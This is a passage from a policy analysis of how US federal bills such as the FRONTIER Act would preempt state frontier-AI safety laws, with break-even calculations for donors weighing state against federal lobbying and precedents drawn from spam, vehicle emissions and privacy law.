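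Their draft of 4 June would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could have kept their general laws and their rules on how people and companies use AI after its release. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced federal requirements for safety plans and outside audits. The audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

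Saxena reports that Trahan's office named two California laws the freeze would affect. AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942 require AI companies to watermark content their systems generate. The office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Companies would have followed the federal version of those duties, and the states could not have enforced their own.

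A preempted law normally stays on a state's books, so SB 53 could have come back into force if Congress had let the freeze lapse. But a state would have had no power to respond to new risks in the meantime. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Fiefia, one of the signers, was still attacking the freeze in December, when he told the panel that Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

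The draft had little support on the left. Hendrix lists Public Citizen, the consumer technology group Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, among the groups that objected. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

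### Section 9(b) of the July bill

Trahan and Obernolte responded by making the override narrower and giving it no expiry date. Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, audits and other outside checks related to that risk, and reporting of safety incidents.

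Section 9(c) then lists the powers that states would keep. These "savings clauses" protect:

- general laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for people and companies that use or deploy AI, as long as they put no substantive duties on developers over how they build, test or release models
- rules that protect minors from harm caused by AI
- rules on state governments' own purchases and uses of AI

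Section 9 does not define the word "new". A state could argue that only obligations adopted after the federal act are new, in which case SB 53 would survive. A company could reply that any obligation beyond the federal ones is new, whatever its date. The company has the better argument, since the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also says that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but judges do not have to follow the summary.

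The bill's definition of a developer creates a second difficulty. Its federal duties apply only to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, but section 9 counts anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model as a developer. The bill ties the term "catastrophic risk" to frontier models, which should limit the bans on state disclosure and audit rules to those models. The ban on state incident rules is broader and covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A state might therefore be unable to make a smaller developer report an incident that no federal rule covers.

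On the most natural reading, the July bill would displace the central duties in all three frontier laws. California and New York would lose their requirements for safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois would also lose its audit requirement. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive, because rules about how a company treats its staff fall outside the three areas. That protection matters because the bill provides no channel of its own for such reports, an omission Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

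California's two laws from September 2026 would probably survive too. Assessment under SB 813 is voluntary, so the law imposes no obligation on developers, and AB 1405 regulates auditors. The June draft would have covered AB 2013 and SB 942, but those laws have little to do with catastrophic risk and appear to fall outside the July clause.

The savings clause for general laws would protect California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which does not rely on SB 53. If Utah had enacted HB 286, federal preemption would have voided its requirements for a general safety plan and incident reports, but not its requirement for a child protection plan.

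In return, a state attorney general who opts in could sue for the federal penalties, which are far higher than SB 53's. The attorney general would have to notify the US Justice Department, and the state's case would pause if the department sued over the same violation. A state with a strict attorney general might prefer this to enforcing its own weaker law, though Washington would still decide what the duties are.

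Section 5 of the bill would also override state law by protecting licensed verification organisations from lawsuits when a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Victims could sue only in federal court, and only if they could prove that the organisation's wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. States could not hold these organisations liable for ordinary carelessness, even though the federal system would depend heavily on them.

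The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge now supports the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the main safety groups in Washington, called it an improvement but still objected to the preemption.

### Trahan turns the ceiling into a floor

On 19 November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan released an outline that replaces the July clause with "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people better. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. She had not published the full text by late November.

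A floor would preserve less of the existing state laws than it appears to, because the federal duties in the July bill are mostly stricter. The bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would override SB 53's 15-day deadline. New York's deadline is the same as the federal one, and the state fines are much lower. State law would be stricter mainly in marginal cases. For example, a frontier developer with $600 million in revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would have heavier duties under the state laws than under the federal bill.

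The floor is valuable mainly because it would let states go further in future. New York's new office could keep adding reporting requirements, and a state could require outside assessments of companies that are too small for the federal assessment requirement.

Someone would have to decide what counts as more protective. Suppose a state law gives companies more time to report incidents than the federal act does, but covers many more kinds of incident. A judge who compares the laws rule by rule might strike down the state's deadline and keep its broader definition, while one who compares them as a whole could rule for or against the state law. If the final text doesn't define "more protective," companies will have an incentive to challenge any state rule that differs from the federal one.

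| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would probably spare | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act once signed | Laws that are not about AI | 10 years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, including the three frontier laws | General laws on fraud, consumers and children; state purchasing | Not stated |
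| Draft bill, June 2026 | The three frontier laws, AB 2013 and parts of SB 942 | General laws; rules on the use of AI | 3 years unless renewed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | AB 2013, SB 942, SB 813 and AB 1405; rules protecting minors | Permanent |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only the weaker parts of the three frontier laws | Any stricter state rule | No text published |

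### The argument over one national rule

The trade group CCIA makes a fiscal case for preemption. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

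It also has little bearing on frontier laws, because those apply to a small number of very large companies, which can follow all three laws with a single compliance programme. Most of any saving would have to come from overriding other state laws, such as rules on hiring or chatbots, which the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave in place.

Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave the panel a more concrete example. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do so. This is a real problem for a company subject to both, but the July bill would not solve it either, because it protects state rules for minors, including age verification.

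EPIC also wants strong national rules. Butler told the same panel that a strong enough federal law could serve as a common standard, with courts resolving any direct conflict between state and federal rules as they usually do. He disagrees with CCIA mainly over how strict that standard should be and whether states may exceed it. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective", so a deal may be possible if the industry values consistency more than light rules.

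State lawmakers have a stronger argument about timing. They have passed laws while Congress has not, and a federal ceiling would stop them from updating those laws even if Congress never revised the federal one. AI developers change their products much faster than Congress usually amends a statute. The main counterargument for someone worried about catastrophe is that the July bill includes powers no state has, such as the power to suspend a dangerous model. Accepting a ceiling might be reasonable if Republicans would not vote for those powers without one.

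The value of that trade depends on how well the federal government uses its powers. An administration that dislikes regulation could license lenient verification organisations and never issue an emergency order. States could do little about this under a federal ceiling, but under a floor they could still write stricter rules.

### After the November election

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which makes a federal ceiling on state AI laws much harder to pass. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker, and his party largely opposed the June freeze. Any new moratorium would need many Democratic votes in both chambers.

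Trump has an obvious reason to veto Trahan's new version, which would set a federal floor, though he has made no known threat to do so. He has asked for preemption since 2025, and the White House "has been skeptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies", according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trahan's bill would impose those requirements without giving him the uniform national rule he wants. Even a united Democratic party would need some Republican senators to bring the bill to a vote, and many more to override a veto.

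Each side can therefore probably block the other until at least January 2029. A compromise is possible, and a serious AI accident could change many votes. But none of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive law soon. Butler did not expect the president to sign one within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one by then.

Republicans have one more chance before January because they control both chambers until the new Congress meets. Obernolte said in September that he hoped to combine the FRONTIER Act with 11 other AI bills for a House vote in December. That would require agreement with Trahan, who has since rewritten the part Obernolte most needs. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

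The annual defence bill is the most likely way for any AI provision to pass at the end of the year. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding the chip export restrictions to it. A preemption clause would be much harder to add because Senate Democrats could block it, and they have little reason to accept it in December when they could still block it in January.

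The states will probably pass more laws. Democrats won six more governorships in November, which gives them 30, and took full control of six more state governments. The administration can still use the task force, the FTC proposal and the threat to broadband money, whichever party runs Congress. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah's 2027 session, and the White House may contact Republican leaders there again.

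## How should the risk of preemption change the split?

Preemption risk alone is rarely a good reason to give up on state politics. In the hypothetical example below, a state law is the better target even if it is more likely than not to be preempted. The risk usually matters less than how much the law would add and how much easier it is to pass than a federal one.

### The break-even chance of survival

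Suppose $1 million raises a state bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points and a federal bill's by 0.5 points, and that the state law is worth 30 per cent as much as the federal one while both are in force. Assume for now that the federal law would be permanent, and let s be the state law's chance of surviving.

state gain = 0.05 × 0.3 × s = 0.015s

federal gain = 0.005 × 1 × 1 = 0.005

State and federal spending produce equal gains when s, the law's chance of surviving, is 0.005 ÷ 0.015, or one third. Above that, state money is the better value. At the 60 per cent used in earlier examples, it does 1.8 times as much good as federal money. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

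| Change to the example | Break-even chance of survival |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| $1 million adds 10 points to the state bill's chance | 17% |
| $1 million adds 2 points to the state bill's chance | 83% |
| $1 million adds 0.1 points to the federal bill's chance | 7% |
| $1 million adds 2 points to the federal bill's chance | Above 100%, so federal money is always better |
| State law worth 60% of the federal one | 17% |
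| State law worth 10% of the federal one | 100% |
| Federal law has a 50% chance of surviving | 17% |

The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them has the same effect, and the ones that matter most are those a donor is most likely to get badly wrong. A state law's chance of surviving is probably between 30 and 95 per cent, about a threefold range. An estimate of the effect of $1 million could easily be off by a factor of ten, as Michael Dickens's range for the price of a vote was. The law's value varies at least as much, from almost nothing for a fourth copy of SB 53 to perhaps half the value of the federal law if a state required outside assessments.

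A donor therefore learns more by asking what a bill would add than by forecasting what Congress will do. If a state law is worth only 10 per cent as much as the federal one, state spending can at best be as effective as federal spending, even if Congress never preempts the state law.

The threat of preemption also makes state bills harder to pass. Frontier AI bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed under federal pressure, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Critics of an AI liability bill in Missouri warned that it could cost the state $900 million in broadband funding. If such pressure cuts the effect of $1 million from 5 points to 2.5, the break-even chance of survival doubles to 67 per cent. Money therefore has more effect in states whose leaders will ignore the White House, although an act of Congress would still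 displace their laws.

### How long a law has to last

A single chance of survival leaves out time. If Congress has the same chance, h, of displacing the law each year, then:

chance of surviving t years = (1 − h)ᵗ

| Yearly risk | Survives 2 years | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Expected years in force, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 7.6 |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 5.9 |
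| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% | 2.3 |

Suppose a donor expects the greatest danger in five years and thinks the law will do little before then. In the original example, state and federal spending are about equally good when the yearly risk of preemption is 20 per cent. If the danger is two years away, state spending is better even at 30 per cent. If it is ten years away, state spending is better only when the risk is about 10 per cent or less. If instead every year of the next ten counts equally, state spending is better until the risk passes about 21 per cent.

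Nobody has a good estimate of the yearly risk. Congress passed no preemption law between mid-2025 and early December 2026, but that record is too short to rule out a high risk. Even with a yearly risk of 30 per cent, a state law would have had a 59 per cent chance of lasting those eighteen months. The longer record is reassuring. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Preemption Choice* reports that Congress and federal agencies "have seldom preempted state power", though they have recently become more aggressive. But on many of the subjects in that record, no industry was spending tens of millions of dollars to override the states.

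The risk isn't really constant either. It looks low while Democrats control Congress and Trump is president, and it could jump in January 2029.

An early state law can be worth having even if Congress is certain to displace it. Suppose the state law takes effect two years before any federal law could, and Congress then overrides it. Over ten years, the state law is in force for two and the federal law for eight, so $1 million yields 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.003 at the state level and 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 at the federal level. Federal money is slightly better, but the two would be equal if the state law lasted another eight months. A donor who thinks the next two years are unusually dangerous might prefer the state law.

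California's spam laws show how much timing can matter. The state's first spam law, passed in 1998, required senders to label advertisements and give people a way to opt out, according to FindLaw's *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*. A much stricter law, SB 186, was due to take effect on 1 January 2004 and would have banned commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it. A federal law, the CAN-SPAM Act, took effect the same day and displaced the ban before it could operate. By then, the campaign for the 1998 law had secured about five years of protection.

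### What Congress puts in place of the state law

The formula assumes that a state law loses all its value once it is displaced, which is right only if the federal law is a ceiling that imposes no duties of its own. The 2025 moratorium would have been such a ceiling. Companies could have dropped the safety plans and incident reports that states required, and the money already spent on those laws would have been worth only what they achieved while in force. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the White House's March 2026 blueprint would likewise replace the most important state laws "with essentially nothing".

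A federal ceiling with duties like the state's is very different, because companies still have to do what the state law required. Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, thinks an even swap of this kind would be "a very reasonable compromise". He predicts in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) that most of the AI safety community would support it or at least stay neutral.

Federal duties might protect people better than state duties with the same wording. Under the June draft of the House bill, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety plans. California has no such power, and Bullock points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory plan. He also worries that Illinois's auditors will compete to be lenient because the companies they audit choose and pay them. A federal agency could license auditors and withdraw the licences of bad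 ones. These advantages depend on the people in charge, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

An even swap still ends the states' power to pass stricter laws. Bullock thinks the laws states might pass from 2027 to 2029 matter more than the ones they already have. An even swap can therefore preserve most of the value of a donor's past state spending while making further state spending on the same subject nearly worthless.

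How much credit past spending deserves depends on what Congress would have done without the state law. Suppose a law has a 30 per cent chance of staying in force, just below the break-even point. The remaining 70 per cent is split equally between a ceiling with no duties and a ceiling with matching duties. If the state law deserves a quarter of the credit for the matching duties, its effective chance of survival is:

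0.30 + (0.35 × 0.25) = 0.39

That is above one third, so state money is the better value again.

If a federal floor imposes duties as strict as the state's, past state spending mostly insures against lax enforcement or repeal of the federal law. Further state spending is worthwhile only for laws that go beyond the floor.

A swap that looks even may also displace more state laws than its sponsors intended. Bullock expects that judges applying the June draft would have looked at each state law's practical effect, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court took that approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps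 some states' rules on chatbots for children. Donors who accept a federal ceiling in exchange for frontier safety duties could therefore lose the support of child safety groups that had helped them defend state laws.

### Spam, cars and privacy

Spam regulation is a bad precedent for strict state laws. More than half the states had passed laws against deceptive email while Congress rejected dozens of proposals, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004). Then California's spam ban led marketers to lobby for a weaker federal law that would override it. The CAN-SPAM Act, which President Bush signed on 16 December 2003, lets companies send unsolicited email until the recipient opts out. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes* attributes much of the industry's support for the act to preemption.

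Some of the state laws survived because Congress exempted rules against falsity and deception. Washington kept its law because it deals only with those subjects, according to the state's attorney general. People can still sue under that law and a similar one in California, according to CompliancePoint's *Beyond CAN-SPAM*, while roughly 15 other states have laws still on the books that the federal act mostly displaced.

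Congress treated California more generously on cars. The Clean Air Act lets the state set stricter vehicle emission standards if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver, and other states may adopt California's rules. In practice, the arrangement depends heavily on who is president. The first Trump administration revoked a waiver for greenhouse gas and zero-emission rules in 2019. The Biden administration withdrew the related preemption rule in December 2021 and reinstated the waiver three months later, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), which opposes California's standards. In May 2025 the Senate voted to cancel a waiver for a later programme, according to CEI's *Senate pulls plug on California's gas car ban*. State rules can therefore remain formally in place while companies wait for an administration more favourable to them.

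An AI bill could borrow from a separate law on fuel economy, which displaces state rules only while a federal standard is "in effect". *Does Federal Law Still Preempt State Standards Relating to Fuel Efficiency?* argues that states could step back in once federal regulation has lost all practical effect, because Congress preferred state rules to no rules, though it acknowledges that other readings are possible. An AI bill could avoid that doubt by stating that state duties return if the federal government stops enforcing federal ones. Safety groups could ask for such a clause even if they cannot get a floor.

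Congress has never passed a comprehensive consumer privacy law, so the state laws are still in force. In 2022, a House committee approved a bill that would have overridden most of them. It stalled after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker, objected that it gave Californians less protection than their own law did. A strong state law gave a powerful politician a reason to block a weaker federal one, the opposite of what happened with spam.

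Three cases are too few to show how often Congress will side with the states. But the two state rules that Congress displaced or cancelled, the email ban and the later car programme, were expensive for a large industry. A duty to publish a safety plan costs frontier developers very little by comparison, so they have less reason to push for a federal law that removes it.

### Is it cheaper to defend state laws in Washington?

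Federal spending can protect state laws by helping to block preemption bills, and blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one. A single successful campaign also protects the laws of every state.

If the federal law is worth 100 points and the existing state laws are worth 40, as in the earlier example, cutting the chance of a ceiling with no duties by one percentage point saves 0.4 points. Spending $1 million on the federal bill gains 0.5 points, and spending it on the state bill gains 0.9 if that bill has a 60 per cent chance of surviving. A defensive campaign would therefore have to cut the risk by about 1.25 percentage points per $1 million to match the federal bill, and by 2.25 to match the state bill. The required cut is smaller if the campaign also preserves the states' power to pass better laws later.

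Such large cuts were more plausible in 2025 than they will be in 2027. Democrats will have 56 senators, 15 more than they need to block a bill, so little risk will be left for the next $1 million to remove. Other groups would also oppose a bare ceiling for their own reasons.

The 99 to 1 defeat of the 2025 moratorium is also weaker evidence than it appears that defending against preemption is cheap, because even one of the moratorium's supporters did not expect it to become law. That supporter, Jay Obernolte, called it a "messaging amendment" and said he had not expected it to get out of committee, MeriTalk reports. He was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. But its progress shows that a symbolic proposal can quickly become a real threat.

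Defenders of state AI laws have to stop every attempt at federal preemption. If they have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of five attempts, they have only a 77 per cent chance of stopping all five. This favours keeping a small permanent lobbying operation in Washington, with money in reserve for a crisis, over spending heavily every year.

Lobbying can also improve a bill that it cannot stop. Nat Purser had concerns about the June draft, but in a statement published by Capitol Releases, Purser credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the improvements in the July bill and welcomed its narrower preemption and strong audit rules. When a bill would block state laws without replacing them, adding equivalent federal duties can preserve nearly as much protection as defeating the bill.

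### Do state laws lead to a federal deal?

Supporters of state action argue that strict state laws make companies willing to accept federal duties in return for a single national rule. *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) applies this idea to climate policy. It builds on earlier work that traced the first major federal air pollution laws partly to the car and soft coal industries, which wanted uniform rules because state laws were becoming stricter and less consistent. Environmentalists who want more than the states can give may turn to Congress at the same time. DeShazo and Freeman call the point where the two sides' interests meet the "regulatory sweet spot".

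If this argument is right, even a short-lived state law could be valuable. Suppose passing the state law would raise a strong federal law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Spending $1 million adds 5 points to the state law's chance, so it also adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or half a point, to the federal law's chance. Spending $1 million directly on the federal bill adds the same half point, so the two are equal on this measure even if Congress preempts the state law immediately.

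Ten points is a lot to expect from one state law, though, and the climate example turned out badly. DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to pass a cap-and-trade system soon, which would limit total emissions and let companies trade permits. Almost twenty years later, Congress has not passed one. State pressure can lead both sides to lobby Congress without producing a federal law.

AI legislation offers some support for the argument. Obernolte had long wanted to override state laws, and in 2026 he accepted federal safety plans and outside audits to get a Democratic partner. But industry groups have been less eager. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA was not among the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. Trahan later switched to a federal floor, which may make companies even less interested because states could still add different rules. Safety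 donors who want strict federal duties may therefore have to accept a ceiling on state rules to get them.

The White House may also offer its concessions to people other than AI safety advocates. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that stronger state AI laws had pressured the administration to act. The administration's talks with Senator Marsha Blackburn paired preemption with protections for children online and measures against deepfakes. In 2025 she had refused to block state laws until Congress passed a children's online safety act and an online privacy framework, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). State laws on catastrophic risk could therefore help to produce a federal deal with no duties on catastrophic risk. Safety donors need allies among the negotiators, which is a reason to spend some money in Washington even if state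 laws are cheaper to pass.

### Do more state laws invite preemption?

Companies can cite every new state law when they complain about a patchwork of rules. But as more states pass laws, more officials and advocates also have something to defend. In May 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said of preemption that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

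State spam laws were not safe from federal preemption just because many states had them. One unusually strict law in the largest state was enough to make the industry seek a federal override, and the resulting act also displaced milder laws in other states. A donor who pays for a strict new state law should therefore consider the added risk to existing laws.

Suppose a new law raises the yearly risk of a bare ceiling from 10 to 15 per cent. The existing laws' chance of lasting five years then falls from 59 to 44 per cent. If those laws are worth 40 points, their expected value falls by 5.9 points. The new law has the same 44 per cent chance of lasting, so if it is worth 30 points, it adds 13.3, and the states still gain more than 7 points overall. If the new law is worth less than about 13 points, it leaves the states worse off.

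A copy of SB 53 would fall below that value, but it would probably raise the risk of preemption by much less than five points because companies could comply using their existing plans. The worst candidate is a law that adds little safety but sets its own definitions and deadlines. Illinois's audit requirement, by contrast, gave people more protection without making companies start their compliance work over.
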